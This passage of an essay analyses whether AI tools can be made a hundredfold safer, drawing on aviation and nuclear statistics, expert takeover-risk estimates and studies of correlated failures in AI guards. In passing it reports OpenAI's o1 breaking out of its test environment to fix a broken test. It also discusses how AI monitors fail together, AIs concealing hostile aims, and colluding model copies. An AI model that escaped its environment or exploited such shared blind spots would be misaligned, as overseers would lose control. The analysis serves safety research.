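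Several readers answered that a specification could list what the AI must not do. One suggested starting with the law. Another recommended the methods of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who has designers identify the outcomes they want to avoid and the system states in which those outcomes could happen.

Byrnes had anticipated this. He argues that an AI that obeys only the letter of its prohibitions will find loopholes however long the list is, while for an AI that obeys their spirit, the list could just say "Don't do bad things." A longer list doesn't solve the problem of making the AI obey reliably in either case.

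This is a good reply where safety depends on the AI's obedience, but some limits work without it. A program without a connection to the bank can't move money, however it interprets the rules. One reader proposed a switch that cuts the power to a data centre and isn't connected to any network. Engineers could make such a switch extremely reliable without understanding the AI, though somebody would still have to know when to use it. Gooen's narrow calls rely on limits of this kind. They are much less useful for an AI that is supposed to run a company, since it needs to spend money and deal with the outside world.

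Another hope is that AI will improve gradually, so that each new system is only slightly outside the conditions of the last tests. Byrnes compares this to worrying that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere and testing steadily larger bombs, which would all seem safe until one ignited it. The comparison fits an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to take over, but many faults show up in small ways first, and gradual testing would catch those. One reader observed that AI companies already write large specifications for their chatbots and expand them as the models improve. People who trust trends more than abstract arguments see no reason yet to expect this to stop working.

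### Reliability in a hostile system

Gooen also argued that making highly reliable products is a large part of solving alignment, since it would let AI do a lot of valuable work at very low risk. Byrnes replied that he saw reliability as part of the problem. If people were plotting a coup against you, you would be better off if they all had dementia. In the same way, an AI with hostile aims would be better at carrying them out if it were more reliable.

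Byrnes considers a system incapable of plotting a coup irrelevant to the most important part of the alignment problem. Spreadsheets and bulldozers also do valuable work at low risk, but nobody expects them to make advanced AI safe.

The coup argument is right about competence but doesn't apply to every kind of reliability, since reliably refusing to leave its sandbox makes a tool safer. However, an AI that refuses in ordinary tests may not refuse when it has a real chance to seize power, so its safety again depends on whether its reliability carries over to new conditions.

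Gooen's best answer is that he expects the market to favour systems that people can understand and steer. He argues that a 1% chance of severe failure is terrible for a business and that there is a lot of money in doing better, though he says the many companies trying are mostly failing. A few years earlier he was more worried, because AI seemed to be heading towards systems like AlphaZero, which mastered board games by playing against itself. Its reasoning was almost impossible to follow. People can direct a language model in plain English, and if something replaces language models, Gooen thinks it will more likely than not be no scarier.

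Byrnes gave three reasons to doubt this. A truly dangerous AI would be clever enough to seem harmless until it could act irreversibly. Companies could make money for a while from an openly misaligned AI, as long as they kept control of its rewards. And researchers build impressive systems without any profit motive, as they did with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero.

Whether the safety of narrow tools would carry over depends partly on what advanced AI will be, and Gooen and Byrnes disagree about that. Gooen pictures organisations building agents from long lists of specialised calls. Byrnes thinks people will eventually invent a single design that can work out anything for itself. His model is the human brain, which has produced all of science and industry while barely changing in 100,000 years. Work on narrow reliability would apply to most of the AI that matters if Gooen is right, but would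 apply little to the most dangerous systems if Byrnes is. Evidence about present tools can't settle the question, because it is about future systems.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Holden Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents started a long argument about what developers would choose to build. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012), then running the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donating to the organisation now called MIRI. One of his complaints was that it assumed advanced AI would be an agent.

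Karnofsky's model of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver is free to ignore it, and nothing about how the program works would lead it to trick anyone. He thought nearly all software, including an AGI, could work like this. Some people objected that others would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. Karnofsky answered that this called for security measures to stop them, since anyone that reckless would probably ignore a theory of safe agents.

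Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, pointed out in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that most software acts without anyone's approval. A car applies stability control without the driver's approval, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds. People notice the programs that make suggestions because those are the ones they deal with.

Yudkowsky also doubted that requiring a person's approval would provide much protection. If an AI proposed a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, nobody could check by hand that the protein would fold as predicted. The designers might then require the AI to give explanations that people understand. But an AI that picks its explanations for their effect on the user's beliefs is already choosing actions that influence a person, and its designers would have to ensure it was honest. Yudkowsky concluded that a safe tool would need much of the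 same research as a safe agent.

By September 2016 Karnofsky had largely changed his mind. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) says he once thought the distinction between tools and agents might explain why so few AI experts were worried, but then found that most of them had not considered the matter. In a longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he adds a technical reason. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, it might be much easier to build a good agent than a good tool. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

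Gwern (2016) makes the fullest case against tools in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, with an economic argument and a technical one. The economic argument is that people are slow. If a person's checking takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the whole process.

The pressure to remove the person also grows as the program gets faster. Suppose the person and the program each take one second per decision. Removing the person cuts the time from two seconds to one, which doubles the speed. If the program becomes ten times faster, removing the person cuts the time from 1.1 seconds to 0.1, which makes decisions eleven times as fast.

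People may also stop being useful for checking a tool's output. Gwern cites "advanced chess", in which players compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The technical argument is that an agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always choose not to act. It can also choose which data to learn from and how long to think about a problem, so the best agent should be at least as intelligent as the best tool. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how large the agent's advantage is. Language models gained much of their ability by predicting a fixed collection of text, without taking any actions. Gwern points out, however, that GPT-3 also learnt to imitate agents just by predicting what people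 had written.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly claims that newer models behave more like agents as training makes them more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

In Google DeepMind's report, Genewein and colleagues reach a more moderate conclusion. They accept that an AI could in theory be superhuman without being an agent, and they mention proposals such as Scientist AI. But they expect the AI systems with the greatest impact to be fully autonomous agents, because human feedback is slow and expensive. They also warn that a system whose only aim is to predict well could have an incentive to make the world more predictable, or to steer users towards easier questions. To remove this incentive, Bengio's team proposes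 training that never rewards a prediction for its effects.

Recent examples in *From AGI to ASI* support the critics of tools. By 2026, AI had translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It had also found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers. Requiring a person to approve every step would have made either job much slower.

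Gooen's picture still partly holds. Today's agents mostly run on language models inside scaffolds, and their developers can still split up the work and restrict access. But the claim that developers will stay with narrow tools because they are good enough looks weak. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, or stop it in places. Developers would need that kind of pressure to stay with narrow tools, at least for work where speed is worth a lot of money.

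### Tools that are dangerous when they work

A narrow tool could do great harm even if all four premises were true, because none of them concerns what people use it for. The clearest case is biology, where a program that designs proteins could, without making any mistake, help one user make a medicine and another make a poison. Drug-discovery methods have similarly advanced the design of chemical weapons.

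For such a tool, a hundredfold cut in errors does nothing to reduce misuse and could increase it, because someone trying to make a poison would also benefit from designs that work the first time. This is Byrnes's point about the coup, except that the hostile aims belong to the user. The same goes for a program that finds security flaws, since a list of flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders.

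The danger a design tool adds depends on what else its user would need. Turning a design into a weapon still takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so the design alone may leave the hardest steps undone. The danger grows if other AI systems make those steps easier. The tool's owners can reduce the danger by restricting access and refusing dangerous requests, but a safety figure based on the tool's mistakes would not reflect these precautions.

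A tool can cause harm even when every user means well. Gwern notes that navigation programs have drawn complaints for making traffic worse in places such as Los Angeles. Each driver gets good advice, but so many follow it that the traffic changes. Karnofsky's example of a safe tool was Google Maps, which is safe for a single driver.

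## How big a gain is a hundredfold, and would it be enough?

A hundredfold safety gain is a great achievement by the standards of other industries. Airlines have come close to it in about fifty years. But some experts put the risk from advanced AI so high that cutting it a hundredfold would still leave far more risk than people accept from nuclear power.

### What airlines achieved

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Boaz Barak says airline deaths per trillion passenger-kilometres took 50 years to fall by a factor of roughly 100. The data broadly support him. In *Aviation safety evolution (2019 update)*, a blog post based on the Aviation Safety Network's database, Javier (2020) found that the rate fell from 3,218 in 1970 to 40 in 2019, a factor of about 80.

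Other measures show smaller gains. Over the same period, fatal accidents per million flights fell from 6.35 to 0.51, a factor of 12. The 39-fold fall in deaths per passenger boarding is in between. Barak's measure shows the largest gain partly because flights have become longer. Most accidents happen around take-off and landing, so doubling the length of a flight roughly halves its risk per kilometre without making the plane any safer. Arnold Barnett told MIT News that he prefers deaths per boarding because passengers would want to know their odds of dying on a particular flight.

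By Barnett's measure, the risk of flying has halved about once a decade. At that rate, a hundredfold gain takes about 65 years, so airlines haven't achieved one yet.

Barak also cites one fatal accident in 16 million flights, which looks too favourable. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted one in 5.6 million for 2021–2025, compared with one in 3.5 million for 2012–2016. Such low rates vary a lot from year to year. Of the 394 people who died on board in 2025, 305 died in two crashes.

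Barnett suggests that the fall came from a combination of technology such as collision-avoidance systems, extensive training, and the work of regulators and accident investigators. Airbus sorts jets into four generations, whose fatal accident rates were 3.0, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 per million flights. In the newest generation, a computer stops the pilots from taking the plane outside its safe limits. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, these jets have an 89% lower rate of accidents in which the crew loses control and the aircraft is destroyed. That is a ninefold reduction for one kind of accident, though some of it may be due to better training at the airlines that buy new planes.

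How people run an airline seems to matter about as much to safety as the planes do. In 2018–2022, passengers in the least safe group of countries were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest group. That gap is nearly as large as the world's safety gain over fifty years, even though airlines everywhere buy their planes from the same few manufacturers. Safety can also improve faster than it usually has. In 1997, American regulators, manufacturers, airlines and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studied thousands of accidents and incidents. By 2007 it reported that the US fatality rate had fallen by 83%, a factor of about six in ten years.

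Barak thinks AI safety will be harder, because AI might go from the equivalent of bicycles to spaceships in a decade. For a system to become a hundred times safer in ten years, its failure rate would have to fall by 37% a year, compared with Barnett's 7% for flying. Barak also points out that aviation has one outcome to track, whether the plane landed safely, while a general AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can. Narrow tools largely avoid this second difficulty. For example, a hospital can judge its prescription reader by the number of wrong doses.

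### Counted gains and calculated gains

Anaesthesia may have improved even faster than flying. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine put deaths from anaesthesia at about 1 in 5,000 in the early 1980s and at 1 in 200,000 to 300,000 by the late 1990s. That would be a 40- to 60-fold fall in less than twenty years. Doctors often attribute the improvement to monitors that measure the oxygen in a patient's blood and the carbon dioxide in their breath.

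These figures depend on judgements about which deaths to count, because a patient may die from the anaesthetic, the operation, the illness or, often, some combination. In 2002 the anaesthetist Robert Lagasse reviewed the evidence and put the rate at about 1 in 13,000. If both his figure and the one for the early 1980s were right, the gain was less than threefold.

Nuclear reactor design offers an example of a hundredfold safety gain, at least by calculation. The American company Westinghouse calculated that its AP1000 reactor would suffer core damage about 5 times in 10 million years of operation, compared with 5 times in 100,000 years for existing plants. Its engineers got these numbers by combining estimated probabilities of equipment failures and human errors. Only a handful of AP1000s are running, so experience can't yet confirm the gain.

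Experience with older reactors has been worse than such calculations suggest. One reactor at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide, or about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. Westinghouse's figure for existing plants is equivalent to one per 20,000. The comparison is rough, since Chernobyl had a very different design. A single tsunami caused three of the five meltdowns, and a calculation that treats reactors separately can easily miss an event like that.

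### What safety engineers already ask for

In some industries a hundredfold reduction is a fairly ordinary requirement. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels. For a system that acts only occasionally, the level depends on how often it fails when needed:

| Level | Failures when needed | Risk reduction factor |
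|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A factor of 100 is the boundary between levels 1 and 2. A guardrail that stopped 99 of every 100 harmful actions would sit on that boundary if its failures were as predictable as a valve's. A hundredfold reduction alone would not meet the standard, which also has rules for how engineers must design, document and check a system. The standard relies mainly on those rules for software, because programs don't wear out at a steady rate as valves do.

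Aviation has a much stricter target. American and European regulators want each type of failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They based this limit on past accidents. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they limited all such faults together to one in ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours.

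The same arithmetic applies to AI systems made of many narrow parts. If an insurer's software uses a hundred separate model calls, and an error in any one could send money to the wrong person, each call must be about a hundred times more reliable than the whole system needs to be. A hundredfold gain in every part might then only make up for the number of parts. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so aircraft manufacturers can't show by test flights alone that they have met the target.

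### Stuart Russell's argument

Advanced AI has no accident record to start from, so experts give personal estimates of the probability of a catastrophe. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, until recently a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. The same article quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. His colleague Evan Hubinger gave a figure that September. The journalist Franzen (2026) reports it in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* but does not share Hubinger's fear.

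*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives the most useful estimates for judging a reduction. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates the risk of AI takeover under different levels of effort. In Plan A, countries cooperate closely and spend ten years on safety while AI advances slowly. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for safety work. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead over competitors, which might be two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. In Plan E, almost nobody makes an effort.

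| Estimate by | Harm | Probability | After a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple | Human extinction | 5–8% | 0.05–0.08% |
| Hubinger | Human extinction within a decade | Over 10% | Over 0.1% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | 0.25% |
| Greenblatt, Plan A | AI takeover | 7% | 0.07% |
| Greenblatt, Plan E | AI takeover | 75% | 0.75% |

Going from Plan E to Plan A reduces the risk by a factor of about 11. So even if governments did nearly everything Greenblatt hopes for, he would expect a gain far short of a hundredfold. This makes it hard to believe that better narrow tools alone could make advanced AI a hundred times safer.

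These estimates are uncertain, however. Dalrymple's was between 70% and 80% in 2022 and had fallen below 5% by the time he appeared on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Alignment with Awakening* (2026). That is a larger factor than the one between Greenblatt's best and worst plans. Dalrymple bases much of his optimism on long conversations with AI models, and admits that he can't pass this evidence on to anyone else. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that such warnings don't define the hazard, and asks which outcomes are supposed to be as bad as extinction. He has a point, since the harm has to be defined before anyone can check whether it has been reduced a hundredfold.

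Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares such estimates with the risks people accept from other technologies. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, an interview by Whitworth, he puts the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown at one in ten million per year. He says extinction would be far worse, so its acceptable chance should be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. Transformer reports that he has also said companies must make them "millions of times safer".

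Russell's range of 100,000 to a million implies a present risk of 1 in 1,000. The experts' estimates are much higher. Amodei's 25%, for example, is 25 million to 250 million times Russell's limit.

If the risk is 10%, a hundredfold reduction would bring it down to 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. That would still be 100,000 to a million times higher than Russell's standard allows.

But this compares the 10%, which covers the whole arrival of advanced AI, with a limit for meltdowns that applies every year. If we spread the remaining 0.1% evenly over ten years, the risk is 1 in 10,000 per year, and the gap shrinks to a factor of between 10,000 and 100,000. Over a century, it shrinks to between 1,000 and 10,000. Spreading the risk evenly is reasonable if the danger is steady, but misleading if most of the danger falls in the few years when AI first becomes more capable than people.

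The nuclear benchmark is uncertain too. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, another report of Russell's argument, puts the accepted risk of a meltdown at one in a million per year. The actual record is one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. If we accepted that record and spread the remaining 0.1% risk from AI over a century, that risk could fall within a limit set in Russell's way. But few people regard Chernobyl and Fukushima as acceptable. Russell's limit for extinction is also lenient in one respect, because with eight billion people alive, even one chance in a billion per year amounts to eight expected deaths a year.

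His exact multiple therefore deserves little weight, but his general conclusion holds under most reasonable changes to the numbers. Russell has also asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*. Separate limits would be more useful than one multiple for all of AI, because a hundredfold gain might be more than enough for a tool that files letters but far too little for an agent that could help someone start a pandemic.

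### When use grows faster than safety

With the hospital's prescription tool, growth in use exactly cancelled a hundredfold gain. Faster growth would have left more harm than before. If the severity of each failure stays the same:

new harm ÷ old harm = growth in use ÷ risk reduction factor

Suppose a company's coding agents do a million tasks a year and wrongly delete a customer's data once in every 10,000 tasks, causing 100 losses a year. The company then makes the agents a hundred times safer per task, and customers respond by ordering a thousand times as many tasks. The agents now do a billion tasks a year and cause 1,000 losses, ten times as many as before.

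Aviation shows a milder version of this. The risk per passenger fell to one-seventeenth in 30 years, according to Hayes's *Flying safer than ever*, but deaths fell by only about 80% because the number of passengers trebled. The safety gain outweighed the growth in traffic because traffic grew slowly. Growth in the use of an AI tool would cancel a hundredfold safety gain in less than seven years if use doubled every year, and in two years if it grew tenfold every year.

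Severity can grow as well. On The Cognitive Revolution, the host Nathan Labenz worried about agents that betray their users once in a thousand tasks as those tasks get longer. An agent that runs a project for a month can do more damage than one that answers an email, even if it betrays its user no more often per task. Dalrymple proposes having many agents work together so that a betrayal by any one of them doesn't matter. He wants them to run on different models with different instructions, which matters because copies of one model might all betray their users for the same reason.

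The total chance of a catastrophe that can happen only once grows each time people take the risk. If each new generation of AI carried a 0.1% chance of extinction, and companies released ten generations, the total would be about 1%, which is a tenfold reduction from 10% rather than a hundredfold one.

### Is a partial gain worth having?

Even a small reduction in extinction risk is valuable because so many lives are at stake. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1% (meaning 0.1 percentage points), the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. By the same arithmetic, a hundredfold reduction from 10% to 0.1% would save about 800 million lives in expectation.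 Jacob Tsimerman, the institute's founder, admits that a treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more than mathematics, but he thinks the world needs both.

A hundredfold gain would be worth having even though it falls short of Russell's standard. Aviation reached its present safety through many improvements, most of them much smaller than that. Narrow tools also cause ordinary harms, such as wrong drug doses in hospitals, that are worth preventing whatever happens with advanced AI.

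Others worry that partial gains will make people complacent. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses "safety washing" for token gestures that let companies and governments look responsible while they neglect catastrophic risks. A company could easily use a truthful hundredfold figure for a narrow tool in this way, because many readers would think it applied to all the company's AI. Real gains can also make people careless. Aviation accident rates have fallen for decades, but Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* still warns the industry about "the trap of complacency".

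Russell told Whitworth about the head of an AI company who expects governments to regulate properly only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. If that is right, tools that prevent small disasters might also prevent the warning that would lead people to stop a large one. That is a poor reason to leave the tools unsafe, because it would mean letting thousands of people die in the hope that politicians respond well. Airlines learn a lot from incidents in which nobody dies, and AI companies could similarly investigate their own near misses and publish the findings.

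The worry about complacency is stronger when a safety gain changes what people decide to build. Cutting a system's risk from 10% to 0.1% is a large benefit if the company was going to release the system anyway. If the company would otherwise have cancelled it, and nobody else would have built it, the same safety work has raised the risk from zero to 0.1%. An insurer that would never have given an agent access to its bank account may do so once a supplier promises a guard that is a hundred times better. The agent's risk should then be compared with that of the clerks who make the payments now.

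## What would make a system a hundred times safer?

To make a system a hundred times safer, engineers can't overlook any cause of more than 1% of failures or let a single flaw defeat several safeguards at once. They can often tell from simple arithmetic that a design will fall short before anyone tests it.

### How much of the risk a safeguard covers

Most safeguards work against some causes of harm and do nothing about the rest. The earlier formula for a hundredfold better tool can be adapted to any of them. If a safeguard covers a share f of the risk and cuts that share by a factor of k, then:

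remaining risk = (1 − f) + f/k

The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the fraction of the original risk that remains. If a safeguard prevents every failure of the kinds it covers, and those kinds make up 95% of the risk, the other 5% remains and the factor is only 20. To reach 100, a perfect safeguard has to cover 99% of the risk, and an imperfect one has to cover more. For example, a safeguard that cuts the covered risk two-hundredfold has to cover 99.5%.

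Suppose that of every 100 wrong doses from the hospital's prescription tool, 80 come from misread handwriting, 15 from misplaced decimal points, 4 from confusing two patients, and 1 from causes nobody has identified. Eliminating the handwriting errors would make the tool 5 times safer. Eliminating the decimal errors as well would make it 20 times safer, and eliminating the patient mix-ups too would make it 100 times safer. The last fix prevents only 4 wrong doses, but it improves safety fivefold, as much as the first fix, which prevents 80. Engineers usually fix the most common faults first, so they will see most of the reduction in errors early, but the hundredfold claim will depend on the rare faults, about which they have the least data.

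### Safeguards that fail together

A company can also use several safeguards in sequence. If one misses 10% of an agent's harmful actions and a second misses 10% of those, 1% get through, a hundredfold reduction. But this assumes that the safeguards fail independently, meaning that the harmful actions the first one misses are no harder for the second to catch than other harmful actions.

A common-cause failure is one flaw or event that defeats several safeguards at once, as the tsunami did at Fukushima. Suppose each guard misses 10% of harmful actions, and a tenth of those misses have a common cause, such as a type of attack that neither guard recognises. Then 1% of harmful actions pass both guards because of the shared weakness. Each guard misses another 9% independently, so both miss a further 9% × 9%, or about 0.8%. In total about 1.8% get through, which makes the factor about 55. A third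 guard with the same weakness would raise the factor only to 93, while three fully independent guards would give 1,000. Adding more guards with this weakness would never quite raise the factor to 100, because the 1% would still get through.

In N-version programming, separate people write the same program and the finished programs vote. Software engineers once hoped that programs written this way would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests.

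In a million further tests, six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

The students had made similar mistakes without copying. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student had allowed for only one of these. Knight and Leveson cautioned that other programs might give different results. They concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

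Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They varied the agent software, the model and the programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Most of the failures came from one geometrical mistake. Many programs used the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them, which isn't always the same.

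Majority voting among three programs still cut failures about threefold, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed less than once in the million tests, so common causes account for nearly all of the failures that remained.

Using two programs improves safety more if the system can safely stop when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe railway signals near Gothenburg that turned red whenever their two control programs disagreed. The Airbus A310 similarly disconnected its automatic slat and flap control when two programs differed by too much, and the pilots could still land the plane. Such a system fails dangerously only when both programs are wrong in the same way. A company could do the same with AI guards by having the agent stop and ask a person whenever the guards disagree, as long as stopping is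 safe and doesn't happen too often.

### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Guards built on models from different companies may not fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33%. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

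Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel of nine models from seven developers. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. On 51 of 1,000 pairs all nine were wrong, while independence would have predicted fewer than one such pair. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula converts the correlation into the number of independent votes that a panel of n models is worth:

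effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of models with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The test may exaggerate the problem, because Kohli counted a judgement as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and people often disagree about such sentences. But the difficulty of the sentences explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

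A related formula shows what correlation does to a pair of guards. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it for two models that check the same claims. If the models miss errors with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then:

probability that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two guards each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses have a correlation of 0.39, 4.5% of harmful actions get past both. That is a 22-fold reduction, compared with 100-fold if the guards were independent. With a correlation of 0.26, the reduction is 30-fold, and each guard would have to miss only about 3.5% to reach 100-fold.

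Gorbett and colleagues found the correlation of 0.26 for pairs of models from different families, using one method of reading the models' internal activity. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of 0.36. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (9.8%), and with another method it was slightly higher (8.9% versus 8.4%). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, largely because some models were much more accurate than others. Someone choosing a second guard should therefore give more weight to its accuracy than to who made it.

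Researchers can find some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that both do this share an error. The check misses cases where both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one, because this looks the same as a correct answer.

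Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs had predicted 2.3%. Choosing among the models' answers cannot solve a problem that every model got wrong, so voting could not have raised the score above 94.8%. The 5.2% figure is rough because it rests on 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong at once.

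The results for software are no better. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the average success rate from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all five programs, this share was only 24%. Failures also coincided more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest number a program had to accept. This is a problem for layered safeguards, because a second safeguard often matters most in unusual situations.

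The fact that nobody has seen two safeguards fail together doesn't show that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs. A designer has better reason to expect different failures from safeguards that work in different ways. A language model and a program that limits the size of payments can both fail, but a cleverly worded email that fools the model has no effect on the limit.

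### Long tasks and voting

Small failure rates per step matter more in longer tasks. If steps fail independently and any failure ruins the task, a tool with a 1% failure rate per step fails a 100-step task with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Cutting the rate per step a hundredfold, to 0.01%, cuts the task's failure rate to about 1%, a 64-fold reduction. At that rate per step, the tool would still fail a million-step task, in which it would make about 100 mistakes.

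In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed the task without a mistake, even though the small, cheap language model they used made errors. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a halfway point and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves.

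Their system, MAKER, made separate model calls for each move. Every call received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and had to return one move and the resulting position. MAKER repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the probability that the right answer wins is:

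1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Here k is the lead in votes that the winner needs. For a model that errs once in 100 calls, a lead of two reduces errors to about one in 9,800, almost a hundredfold gain, and a lead of three reduces them to about one in 970,000. A lead of two requires only about twice as many calls. The necessary lead grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps in the task.

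Voting can make a tool a hundred times more reliable with little extra computation, but only if the errors are mostly random. It makes the model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a model reads a certain doctor's 7 as a 1 on 60% of attempts. If the prescription tool requires a lead of three votes, it will enter the wrong number 77% of the time.

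Meyerson and colleagues found some repeated errors even in their simple puzzle. In many of these cases, the model's reasoning had gone wrong and it had produced a very long or badly formatted answer. MAKER discarded such answers instead of repairing them, which made the first two votes on a move less likely to both be wrong. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

The puzzle suited the method. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan. They could divide the work into tiny steps, and at each step the model was more likely to give the correct answer than any one wrong answer. Ordinary software could check whether two answers matched. It can also solve the whole puzzle, so the experiment demonstrates a way to correct errors rather than a useful product.

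Some office work has the same form. The insurer's software could ask a model several times for the date of an accident and compare the answers. Deciding whether to believe a customer's story suits this method much less, because the model may be biased in the same direction every time. Choosing the steps is harder still. Meyerson's team report promising early results with a version that breaks down multiplication problems by itself, but they leave open which important tasks can be broken down this way.

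They also suggest that tiny steps could make AI safer, partly because it would be harder for separate calls to conspire. But voting between copies of one model gives little protection if that model is deliberately misbehaving, since the copies may all make the same choice. The experiment didn't test this.

### Restrictions and rules in ordinary code

Removing a system's access to something makes k infinite in the coverage formula for the harms that depend on that access. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, describes an agent that looks after the electrical systems of a fleet of vehicles. It can read measurements and run simulations, but it can send vehicles only reversible commands with fixed upper limits. Ordinary software checks each command first, and if a check fails, the agent does nothing and calls a person.

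Many agents need some dangerous access to be useful. An airline's customer-service agent has to be able to cancel tickets, but the airline can write a rule in ordinary code that rejects a cancellation if the passenger has already taken the flight. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls such rules "symbolic guardrails". A correctly written rule makes violations impossible, whereas a language model used as a guard only makes them less likely.

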